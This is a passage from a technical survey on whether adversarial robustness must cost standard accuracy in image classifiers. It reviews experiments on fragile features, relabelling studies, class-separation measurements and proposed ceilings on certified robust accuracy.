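which is exactly +1 for every x from 0.5 upwards and exactly −1 for every x from −0.5 downwards. The network then adds up the results. With two hidden units per coordinate, it matches the rounding rule for every ε up to 0.5.

The same network would not help in the many-weak-features model, where the adversary can make one class's weak coordinates look exactly like the other's.

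Comparing trained models of different sizes gives weaker evidence. If a larger model has both higher standard accuracy and higher robust accuracy than a smaller one, the data did not force all of the smaller model's accuracy loss. If larger models stop improving, the cause could be a population-level conflict, too little data, or a training method that fails to find a better classifier.

Some later papers wrongly treat Theorem 2.1 as a result about linear or simple classifiers only. Morris and colleagues, for example, describe it as showing that low standard risk and low robust risk are incompatible "over all linear classifiers". They contrast such results with their own theorem on the distance between the robust and Bayes boundaries, which allows any classifier. But the proof of Theorem 2.1 uses only the probability that a classifier answers "positive" in four situations, so the theorem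 also applies to any classifier, as *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) correctly states.

The confusion may come from Theorem 2.2 of Tsipras and colleagues, which does concern only linear classifiers.

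## Whether natural images contain useful but fragile features

Tsipras and colleagues built useful but fragile features into the distribution of the many-weak-features model. The features of photographs and scans aren't specified in advance, so researchers have had to look for fragile ones by studying the classifiers that might use them.

### Weak pixels in handwritten digits

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which treats every pixel as a feature. Tsipras and colleagues trained two linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens in MNIST, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1. They trained one normally and the other against an ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.2. They measured a pixel's usefulness by the size of its correlation with the label, defined as the average of label times brightness. The adversary can shift that average by up to ε, so they expected a pixel to help under attack only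 if the size of its correlation is at least ε. Soft-thresholding gives the same cutoff for independent Gaussian features.

The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels with very low correlations. The adversarially trained one gave none to pixels below a threshold that depends on ε, and the sum of its absolute weights was 13.7 instead of 41.1. On the training images, the ordinary classifier had 98.4% standard and 13.7% robust accuracy, and the adversarially trained one had 94.1% and 76.1%. (The paper's test figures contain an error, because the adversarially trained classifier's robust accuracy is higher than its standard accuracy, which is impossible.)

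Tsipras and colleagues then trained classifiers normally, first on only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label, then gradually adding weaker ones. Beyond a certain point, each addition raised standard accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. Normal training on only a few strong pixels gave more robustness than adversarial training on the whole image.

Some of the weakest correlations could be accidents of the sample, as Tsipras and colleagues point out. The numbers of heads and tails in N tosses of a fair coin typically differ by about √N, and a classifier trained on finite data also gives weight to such chance imbalances. MNIST has about 12,000 training images of fives and sevens, so chance correlations are typically below 0.01. A pixel with a correlation of 0.1 would be far above that level but still below ε, so it would be both informative and fragile.

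The test covers only linear classifiers, and part of their accuracy loss comes from their simplicity. Tsipras and colleagues adversarially trained a small convolutional network on all ten digits at the same ε. It reached 99.0% standard accuracy, compared with 99.3% after ordinary training, and 92.9% robust accuracy. A network can evidently combine pixels into features that survive the attack, so we can learn little from single pixels about which features a network needs.

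### Attacked images with the wrong label

Nobody can sort a network's features by correlation in advance, because the network forms them during training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a team at MIT found a way to test for fragile features without identifying them:

1. Train a classifier on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, pick a target class and change the image, by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5, until the classifier predicts the target.
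3. Label the changed image with the target class.
4. Train a new classifier on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on original test images with their correct labels.

An ℓ2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, alters each by only about 0.009. To a person, the new training set therefore looks like ordinary pictures with wrong labels, such as a clear picture of a cat labelled "deer".

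In one version of the experiment, the team gave each image a random target class. In the other, they used the next class in the list, so cat images all had deer as their target. They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some classes of the large photograph collection ImageNet into a few broad ones, such as dogs and birds.

| Training labels | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
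|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The last row is the most surprising because no training image's visible content matches its label. A classifier that had learned from that content would label cats as deer, the next class. The trained classifier chose the next class for only 16.2% of test images and the correct class for 43.7%.

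The same thing would happen in the many-weak-features model. In the running example with 900 weak coordinates, if we shift every weak coordinate of a positive input by 0.2 and relabel the input as negative, its weak coordinates look like those of a genuine negative, while x₁ still indicates the positive class 95% of the time. The best classifier for data altered this way treats x₁ as evidence for the opposite class, but the weak coordinates usually outweigh it, so the classifier is right on 99.4% of the original inputs. If the weak coordinates contained no information about the label, the best classifier would reverse x₁ and be right on 5%.

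The MIT team also ran a control in which an adversarially trained classifier supplied the perturbations. Such a classifier makes little use of fragile features, so its perturbations should not add any to the new images. A new classifier trained on these images with next-class labels classified only 5.8% of the original test images correctly and assigned 65.5% to the next class.

A second experiment removed fragile features instead of isolating them. For each training image, the team took a different, randomly chosen image and altered it until it produced the same response as the training image in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the altered image the training image's label. Features that the robust network does not use should be unrelated to this label, because they come from the random image. The team also built a comparison set in the same way with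 an ordinary network. The table shows accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images, under ℓ2 attacks.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

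Ordinary training can produce a partly robust classifier if the images contain fewer fragile features, but adversarial training on the original images works much better.

### Other explanations for the relabelling result

Several researchers published replies in the online journal *Distill* in 2019, and some proposed other reasons why a classifier might learn from wrong labels.

The attack may also transfer robust features. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can change it by at most ε = 0.1. With random labels, the feature is unrelated to the label before the attack. The attack shifts the feature by 0.1 towards each image's new label, so it averages 0.1 among images labelled "cat" and −0.1 among those labelled "dog". A classifier can learn the correct rule from this small difference.

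Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect with ten robust linear features, one for each class. A linear classifier trained on these features alone had 23.5% accuracy when the labels were random, so robust features explain part of the 63.3%. Nonlinear robust features might explain more. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but that figure is for Restricted ImageNet.) With next-class labels the accuracy was 6.8%, worse than guessing, because the robust features indicate the wrong class. The 43.7% accuracy with next-class labels is therefore stronger evidence for fragile features.

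Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images without the perturbations. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, which gave 63.1% test accuracy, then used it to relabel the training images and kept only the 18,768 it labelled wrongly. A new network trained on these unaltered images with their wrong labels classified 49.7% of test images correctly. Wallace concludes that the wrong labels contain information about the network that produced them, and that the new network partly recovers the first network's decision rule. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothes as digits, and a second network trained only on those pictures and labels recognised 91% of real digits.

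Copying alone does not explain the result, however. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) designed attacks that fool one network while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, still answer correctly. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, these attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time but caused the same error in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks.

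Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of attack:

| Attack used to make the training images | Correct on original test images | Gives the "next class" answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Fools only one network | 2.5% | 75.9% |

In both cases, the labels match the attacked network's answers, so copying that network should work equally well. But it works only if the attack also fools other networks, which is expected if ordinary attacks alter features that many networks learn from the data. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) made this argument for the MIT team in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replying to Wallace. They also clarified their claim that some fragile features are useful, and that fixing flaws in models will therefore not make adversarial examples disappear. They said they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to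 useful features.

Nakkiran also gave an example in which a network is fragile even though the data has no fragile features. The images are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier's answers stay the same under changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a network trained on 10,000 images until it fits almost every label, including the wrong ones, changes its answer on nearly all test images after a change of 0.01 per pixel.

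### How many attacks use features of the data

So fragile features and flaws in particular networks both exist. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated how often attacks exploit each. They first repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got similar results, with 62.0% accuracy for random labels and 33.4% for next-class labels. When they used attacks that fool only one network, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, respectively.

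Their measure uses four networks with the same design and training data as the attacked one but different random starting weights. It compares the four networks' average prediction on an image before and after the attack. They scale the difference so that it equals 1 if the attack changes the prediction as much as replacing the image with a real one from the target class would. A score near 0 means the attack exploited a flaw specific to the attacked network. In the table, which covers only successful attacks, scores below 0.1 count as flaws.

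| ε | Accuracy under attack, ordinary network | Share of successful attacks that use flaws | Accuracy under attack, adversarially trained network | Share of successful attacks that use flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |

Even for the ordinary network, flaws account for a larger share of successful attacks at smaller radii, and the share is 39.6% at ε = 3/255. The adversarially trained network resists both kinds of attack better. At ε = 32/255, where its accuracy is only 1.4%, the share of successful attacks that use flaws falls to 3.5%.

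The measure could misclassify a flaw as a feature, because networks of one design trained on the same images might share flaws. A separate test supports the measure. Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured attacked images, as they had the training images. After these changes, ordinary attacked images kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Images that fool only one network kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time. The researchers expect the two kinds of attack to lie on a continuum, with many mixed cases.

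They also estimated the smallest ℓ∞ change that alters the features several networks share. It averaged 0.013 for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and 0.051 for adversarially trained ones. The usual radius of 8/255, about 0.031, lies between the two. The many-weak-features model requires this for the adversary to reverse the fragile features but not the robust ones.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss, is another way to separate the two causes. At ε = 3/255, it reduced the share of attacks that use flaws from 39.6% to 16.2%, but the smallest change that alters shared features stayed at 0.013. As Engstrom and colleagues predicted, removing a network's flaws left the fragile features in place.

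### Whether other training methods use the same features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) doubted that patterns count as features if only one way of training makes use of them. They built robust and non-robust versions of two image datasets by the rebuilding method described above, then trained networks on each version in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three use images without labels: contrastive learning teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion teaches it to remove noise. To test what the networks had learned, they trained a linear classifier on the networks' internal representations.

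The table gives results for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Each figure is a method's accuracy as a share of its accuracy with the original images.

| Training method | Robust version | Non-robust version |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 88% | 65% |
| Contrastive | 78% | 7% |
| Diffusion | 86% | 14% |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest figure across the four methods was 79% for the robust version and 31% for the non-robust version. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

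That conclusion matters less for the conflict between standard and robust accuracy than it may seem to. Training without labels gives a network no incentive to represent a faint pattern that is useful only for telling the classes apart. But a classifier that can use such a pattern gains standard accuracy as long as the pattern predicts the label, even if networks trained in other ways don't represent it. The same paper reports a more serious problem for the other half of the model. Networks trained without labels on the robust version showed hardly any robustness, and even the network trained with labels was less robust under stronger attacks. So the rebuilt images may not isolate robust features either.

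### How much fragile features help, and when they mislead

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to five medical datasets, including tissue slides, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They trained one network on the original images, a second on attacked images with random wrong labels, and a third with the TRADES method, which discourages reliance on fragile features. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

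The network trained on wrong labels did far better than chance on the original test images. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on each class, was 59.2% for nine types of tissue, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% for pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Because the wrong labels were random, robust features may have contributed to these results, as Goh found they did on CIFAR-10.

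The comparison between the first and third networks measures what fragile features add. On ordinary test images, the network free to use all features was better on every dataset, by 2 to 12 percentage points. The researchers then tested both networks on images with changes that no adversary had chosen, such as blur, noise, different contrast and compression. Two of the datasets show the reversal most clearly:

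| Dataset | Test images | All features | Mainly robust features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides | Altered | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans | Altered | 27.7% | 60.9% |

On most of the datasets, though not the chest X-rays, the network that used all features was 8 to 33 points worse on the altered images. Mouton and colleagues caution that they tested only artificial alterations, on 32-by-32-pixel images and with one type of network. They also did not train the networks on altered images, and doing so might have narrowed the gap.

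Fragile features can mislead a classifier on unaltered images too. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of the images, and the adversarially trained network alone on 4.3%. In the many-weak-features model, the rule that uses only x₁ is right and the Bayes classifier wrong on 0.02% of inputs, while the reverse is true on 5%. If the ImageNet disagreements reflect fragile features, those features are much less reliable than the model's average of weak coordinates.

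To test whether natural images contain useful but fragile features, Zhang and colleagues removed the finest detail from the images. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 100% to 23.7% on images that it had classified correctly and the robust network had not. With somewhat milder filtering, its accuracy rose from zero to 31.8% on images that only the robust network had classified correctly. Part of that rise is a selection effect, because the ordinary network had misclassified all of these images and its accuracy on them could not fall.

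The effect of the misleading detail also depends on the image it appears in. When the fine detail of a misclassified image was transferred to an image that both networks had classified correctly, the ordinary network repeated the original mistake only 0.17% of the time. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the group that only the robust network classifies correctly, but other images replaced them and the group stayed nearly the same size. These results suggest that the fragile detail is less consistent across images than the model's weak coordinates, each of which has the same meaning in every input.

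### Whether a robust classifier could do without them

Robustness and standard accuracy conflict at the population level only if the predictive but fragile features also correct mistakes that no robust feature can correct, as the weak coordinates do when x₁ is wrong. None of the experiments above shows that features in natural images do this.

The relabelling experiment would succeed even on a distribution with no conflict between robustness and accuracy. In the many-weak-features model with p = 1, x₁ alone is enough to classify every input, but ordinary training also uses the weak coordinates. In the relabelled data, x₁ always indicates the wrong class, and the same training (with λ = 0.1) gives x₁ a weight of −0.46 and the combined weak feature a weight of 0.41. The resulting classifier correctly labels about 97% of the original inputs. The experiment therefore detects the weak features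 whether or not a classifier needs them. The MIT team's two-coordinate example also contains a fragile feature that no classifier needs.

The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature does not settle the matter either. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a formula for linear features a·x with mean zero:

usefulness under attack = correlation with the label − ε‖a‖*/s

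Here s is the feature's standard deviation, and ‖a‖* is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change a·x. For the average of 900 weak coordinates, the correlation is 0.95. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2, the second term is 1.90, so usefulness under attack is 0.95 − 1.90 = −0.95. For x₁, it is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70.

But Goh points out that a feature can also be useful and fragile because it mixes a robust signal with something useless. Suppose one coordinate always equals the label, and another is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Adding 50 times the noise to the first coordinate gives a feature whose sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. An adversary who changes the noise coordinate by 0.02 can shift the feature by 1, reducing its accuracy to 50%. Dropping the noise would make the classifier both more robust and more accurate.

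Such mixtures cannot explain the accuracy of classifiers trained on next-class labels. An attack on a mixture would change only its useless part, so the new classifier would learn to link the robust part to the wrong class. The experiment therefore distinguishes the two kinds of feature, which the definition does not do.

Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition vacuous, because every distribution has non-robust features under it. For example, if a coordinate is always exactly +1 or −1, we can define a feature that equals the coordinate at those two values and its negative everywhere else. This feature is as useful as the coordinate on inputs from the distribution, but an arbitrarily small change to the coordinate flips the feature's sign.

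A direct test would compare the best classifier that uses only robust features with the best classifier of any kind. Networks trained on the rebuilt images had 85.4% standard accuracy, against 95.3% for networks trained on the originals, but this difference does not measure the accuracy lost by using only robust features. Crawford and colleagues found that a network trained on such images still relied on fragile features. At ε = 8/255 its accuracy under attack was 2.0%, and only about a tenth of the successful attacks used flaws specific to that network. The researchers suggest that robust features are combinations of many fragile ones, so a network can learn the parts without the combination.

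The medical comparison has a different weakness, which is that the network trained with TRADES may not be the most accurate robust classifier. Its lower accuracy on ordinary images could come from a conflict in the data, from too few training images (as in the work of Raghunathan and colleagues), or from the training method.

The ImageNet comparison suggests that robust networks do not use all the usable information in images. At the same ℓ2 radius, the share of images that only the ordinary network classified correctly fell from 12.3% for a small network design to 10.0% for a larger one and 9.4% for the largest. The larger robust networks also classified more images correctly overall, so some of the images that the small one missed did not require fragile features.

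## Whether natural data forces the conflict

Adversarial training lowers standard accuracy on most image benchmarks. When Tsipras and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 to resist changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, its standard accuracy was 79.6%, compared with 92.2% after ordinary training. Their many-weak-features model shows that the data could cause such a loss. Researchers have since studied whether natural images do cause it, mostly by measuring how far apart the classes lie and how ambiguous the images are.

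### The gap between ordinary and robust models

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured the loss in standard accuracy by comparing each of 186 robust models with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar design. The robust models came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same set of four attacks.

| Dataset and attack limit | Robust models | Mean gap (points) | Mean gap, exact design matches only | Standard accuracy of the most robust model | Its accuracy under attack |
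|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 75.1% | 44.8% |

These gaps are approximate. About half of the comparisons use a related design because Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact one. The accuracies for the ordinary models come from papers and code collections that used different training recipes, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models learned from additional data. Still, robust models almost never match the accuracy of their ordinary counterparts, and the few that do better lead by at most 0.4 points.

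A gap between trained models does not prove a population-level conflict, because each trained network is only one point on the plot of standard against robust error, and the Pareto frontier may lie well below it. The 2018 result is an example. At the same radius, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the table has higher standard accuracy than the ordinary network of Tsipras and colleagues. It also withstands attacks on 75.3% of images, compared with 47.1% for the adversarially trained network that Robey and colleagues tested. Since this later, more robust classifier avoided the loss in standard accuracy, the data cannot have forced it.

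Trained models limit how large the conflict can be. The optimal robust classifier's standard error is at most its robust error, which is at most the robust error of any trained model. So if a trained model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is really 75.3%, the optimal robust classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 75.3%. Ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%, which means the data could force a loss of anywhere from zero to about 25 points.

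The main rival explanation is a shortage of training data. Raghunathan and colleagues showed that such a shortage can lower standard accuracy even if a perfect robust predictor exists, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data. The results in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* fit this explanation. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.8% standard and 93.5% robust accuracy on its training images, but 83.5% and 43.5% on new images. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, one robust training method lowered standard accuracy by 3.5 points, but by only 1.5 points with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Dropout also raised the method's robust accuracy.

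Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023), in *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers*, instead attribute the conflict to the continuity of neural networks, whose scores change gradually with the input. They cite a known result that, on some input spaces with holes, there are decision boundaries for which no continuous function is zero exactly on the boundary. They acknowledge that this does not show such boundaries occur in practice. With two classes, the obstacle does not arise if every input has a definite answer, because the distance to the negative region minus the distance to the positive region is a continuous score that is zero only on the boundary. Networks may still have trouble learning such a score, but that would be a limit of training, not of the data.

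### How far apart the classes lie

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* proved that if inputs with different labels are always more than 2ε apart, a rule that assigns each input to the nearest class makes no standard or robust errors. It also measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label in four datasets. In all four, this distance exceeds twice the usual radius, apart from a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. The paper concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

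| Dataset | Usual radius ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The many-weak-features model would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the running example, with 900 weak coordinates and ε = 0.2, two inputs with opposite labels are within 2ε = 0.4 of each other only if all 900 weak coordinates differ by at most 0.4. Each coordinate does so with probability 0.22, so all of them do with probability about 10^−591. The closest pair with opposite labels would be about 3.3 apart, or eight times 2ε, a wider margin than CIFAR-10 has. The test would suggest that a perfect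 classifier exists, but Theorem 2.1 implies that no classifier has a robust accuracy above 95%.

The test fails here because the adversary only needs to reach a point where the opposite label is more probable, not another input in the sample. In a space with hundreds of coordinates, the sample contains almost none of those points. The test has the same problem with photographs. Two unrelated CIFAR-10 images nearly always differ by more than 0.06 in at least one of their 3,072 numbers, whatever they show, so the dataset would probably pass the test even with shuffled labels, apart from near-duplicate images.

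The paper acknowledges that its measurements don't establish anything with certainty about the underlying distribution, but argues that any images close to another class must be too rare to appear in the test set. In the many-weak-features model, however, 5% of inputs have a misleading x₁, and the measured distances would not reveal any of them. The paper also notes that the classes in this model are not separated, because normal distributions extend without limit, but no measurement on a sample could detect that.

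The perfect rule in the theorem also depends on knowing which region belongs to which class. A version built only from the training images assigns a new image the class of its nearest training image, and we can't tell from the measured distances whether that class is correct.

### Measured lower bounds on robust error

Bhagoji and colleagues applied their transport theorem to real images. They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, such as threes and sevens in MNIST, and calculated the lowest robust error any classifier can have on those images.

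For an ℓ∞ adversary, this minimum is zero on CIFAR-10 up to a radius of about 0.2, more than six times the usual radius. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, it is almost always zero below a radius of 0.5. At 0.5 the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the minimum jumps to 50%.

Against an ℓ2 adversary, adversarially trained networks had a higher error than the minimum possible, and the difference grew with the radius, most of all on CIFAR-10. Beyond a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on MNIST, adversarial training failed to converge, although other classifiers could still have done better than chance on those images.

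These bounds are for two classes at a time. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) extended the method to any number of classes in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*. They record which groups of inputs the adversary can make indistinguishable in a "conflict hypergraph", a graph whose links can join more than two points. Since the exact calculation takes too much computation for large datasets, they also devised faster versions that give a range for the optimal loss.

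A measured minimum of zero cannot rule out a conflict. The lowest robust error on a sample is, on average, no higher than the lowest on the whole distribution, because the classifier that is optimal for the distribution can also be used on the sample. For a sample from the many-weak-features model, the measured minimum would be 0%, while the true one is 5%. If the method had found a clearly positive minimum at the usual radii, that would have been evidence of a real limit on robust accuracy, but the alternating intervals example shows that such a limit need not conflict with standard accuracy.

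### Synthetic images with a known Bayes classifier

Eitan Richardson and Yair Weiss avoided the sampling problem by replacing real images with artificial ones from a known distribution. Their 2018 model describes images as a mixture of many Gaussian clouds, each spread out in a few directions and thin in the rest. With a moderate number of clouds, the model generates fairly realistic pictures. It also gives the probability of any image, which generators such as generative adversarial networks (GANs) do not readily do. If we fit one such model to each class, the Bayes classifier for the artificial images picks the class under which an image is most probable.

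In 2021, Richardson and Weiss reported that ordinary convolutional networks trained on such images were fragile even when the Bayes classifier was robust. This suggests that training can produce fragile classifiers without any conflict in the data.

Javanmard and Mehrabi used the same kind of model, fitted to MNIST, to check their theory that the conflict weakens when inputs lie close to a low-dimensional surface. They measured the boundary error of the Bayes classifier.

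The Bayes classifier is robust for some such distributions but not others. According to Dobriban and colleagues' summary of the theory, inputs from two Gaussian classes that are equally spread out in all directions usually lie far from the Bayes boundary if the spread is small. If only one class is extremely thin in some direction, nearly all its inputs lie close to the boundary.

A Bayes classifier can be fragile even when the conflict is small. Suppose two equally common classes are both centred at zero along some direction, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1, and ε = 0.05. The Bayes classifier predicts the narrower class within 0.030 of zero.

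| Predict the thin class within | Standard error | Robust error at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.030 of zero (Bayes) | 1.3% | 53.2% |
| 0.080 of zero | 3.2% | 5.3% |

The adversary can push every input of the thin class across the Bayes boundary. Moving the boundary out by ε almost eliminates this weakness but lowers standard accuracy by 1.9 points.

Results on synthetic images apply to real ones only to the extent that the model generating them is accurate in the space between the classes. A Gaussian mixture fitted to a few thousand images per class describes common images well, but those images provide little information about rare or ambiguous ones. The mixture fills the space between the classes with the smooth tails of its Gaussian components, regardless of how real images are distributed there.

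### Whether Gaussian models fit real images

The theorems about Gaussian mixtures would apply more directly if real classes had roughly Gaussian distributions. Dobriban and colleagues write in a footnote that Gaussian distributions approximate many datasets well, including data generated by GANs.

Raw pixels are unlikely to follow such a distribution, so recent work looks at the internal representations of pretrained networks. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) turned each image into 128 features, fitted one Gaussian per class, and assigned each image to the most probable class. They also applied Mardia's test, which checks whether data are lopsided or have heavier or lighter tails than a normal distribution. They report that every class of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet passes.

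This is weaker evidence about images than it appears, because the researchers trained the features to have that shape. They added layers to an adversarially trained network and trained those layers with a loss that favours equal variance in all directions within each class. For ImageNet, the loss also penalised deviation of each class's features from a normal distribution. The result shows that a network can map images to nearly Gaussian features, but not that the images had this structure beforehand.

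The test results are also hard to interpret because the paper gives average scores of 0.027 for CIFAR-10 and 0.014 for ImageNet without explaining the scale. If these are p-values, they fall below the usual 5% threshold and would count against a normal distribution.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues do not need an exact fit. They measure the difference between the real features and the fitted mixture with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. They prove that

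certified accuracy on the real features ≥ certified accuracy on the fitted mixture − √(KL/2).

Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly, with a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the label. The bound limits the loss to 5 points only if the KL divergence is at most 0.005. Small mismatches add up across features. If the 128 features were independent and each contributed 0.01, the total would be 1.28, and the bound would allow a loss of 80 points.

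On CIFAR-10, Emmanouilidis and colleagues report 90.1% standard accuracy and 78.2% certified accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations of size up to 0.5. The certified figure relies on an estimate of how fast the features change with the pixels, so it is not fully proven.

Even if the Gaussian model fit the features perfectly, that would not settle whether natural images force the conflict. The network that computes the features may already have discarded the fragile detail that an ordinary classifier would use. The loss of standard accuracy would then occur before the Gaussian model is applied, and could not be detected from the features. The training also encourages each class to have equal variance in every direction. Two equally common Gaussian classes with this property have no conflict under an ℓ2 limit if both classes also have the same variance.

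A test of overall shape also provides little information about the region between the classes, on which the conflict depends. In the mixture with means at −3 and 3 and standard deviation 1, only 0.13% of each class lies on the wrong side of the midpoint. A model can fit the other 99.87% very well and still misrepresent how the densities cross.

### Ambiguous labels as a ceiling

Some images have no certain label. A photograph of a dog's back may look like a cat, and an image of 32 by 32 pixels has lost much of the information that could tell them apart. Zhang and Sun (2024) argue in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that this ambiguity limits how robust any classifier can be. They calculate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49% for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2/255. The best certified accuracy at the time was 62.84%, up from 53.89%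 in 2017.

They require a robust classifier to give all points within ε of an input that input's label. They model this by spreading each input's label evenly over the surrounding region, which blurs the distribution and makes the classes overlap more. Blurring with ε = 0.15 raises the Bayes error from 8.5% to 9.2% on an artificial dataset with two crescent-shaped classes, and from 5.4% to 9.7% on another with sharper detail. They then count every input near the boundary of the blurred distribution as an unavoidable error, and add the error from the remaining ambiguity of the other inputs.

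For the two crescents, the resulting ceiling is 85.7%, and a network trained for certified robustness reached 84.2%. This close agreement supports the method on two-dimensional data with a known distribution.

But spreading labels evenly models an adversary who picks a perturbation at random, and the ceiling can be too low for an adversary who picks the worst perturbation. Suppose each of two classes fills an interval of width 2ε, with a gap of 2.1ε between them. A threshold in the middle of the gap makes no standard or robust errors. Blurring moves part of each class into the gap, close to the other class, and the formula counts that part as unavoidable error. It gives a ceiling of about 90%, although the true limit is 100%.

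On CIFAR-10 the calculation also needs the probability density of the images, which have 3,072 coordinates each. Zhang and Sun estimate it with kernel density estimation, which calculates the density at a point from nearby examples. In so many dimensions almost no examples are nearby, so the result depends heavily on the chosen smoothing width.

Other measurements also cast doubt on the CIFAR-10 ceiling. Zhang and Sun put the Bayes error of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST between 3.1% and 5.2%, but Bunzel lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with an error of 0.5%. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison keeps 75.3% accuracy under attack at 8/255, and its accuracy at 2/255 must be at least as high. For a ceiling of 67.5% at 2/255 to hold, the standard attacks would have to miss successful perturbations on nearly 8% of the images. This is possible, but an error in the ceiling is more likely.

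Zhang and Sun reply to the evidence on class distances by pointing out that taking and compressing a picture always loses information. They also cite a study in which people relabelled CIFAR-10 images and disagreed at least once on more than a third of them. A single careless vote counts as disagreement, so this does not mean that a third of the images are ambiguous.

Ambiguity alone doesn't create a conflict either. Random labels raise every classifier's standard and robust error, but they don't necessarily move the best boundary, as in the two-squares example of Suggala and colleagues.

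Ambiguity would cause a conflict between robustness and standard accuracy if details that small perturbations can change resolved it, as the weak coordinates do when x₁ is wrong. For example, a photograph might look equally like a cat and a dog to people but contain a faint pattern that lets an ordinary network predict the dataset's label. The very high accuracy of ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this, but also with networks using visible shapes more accurately than tired annotators do.

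### People reading attacked images

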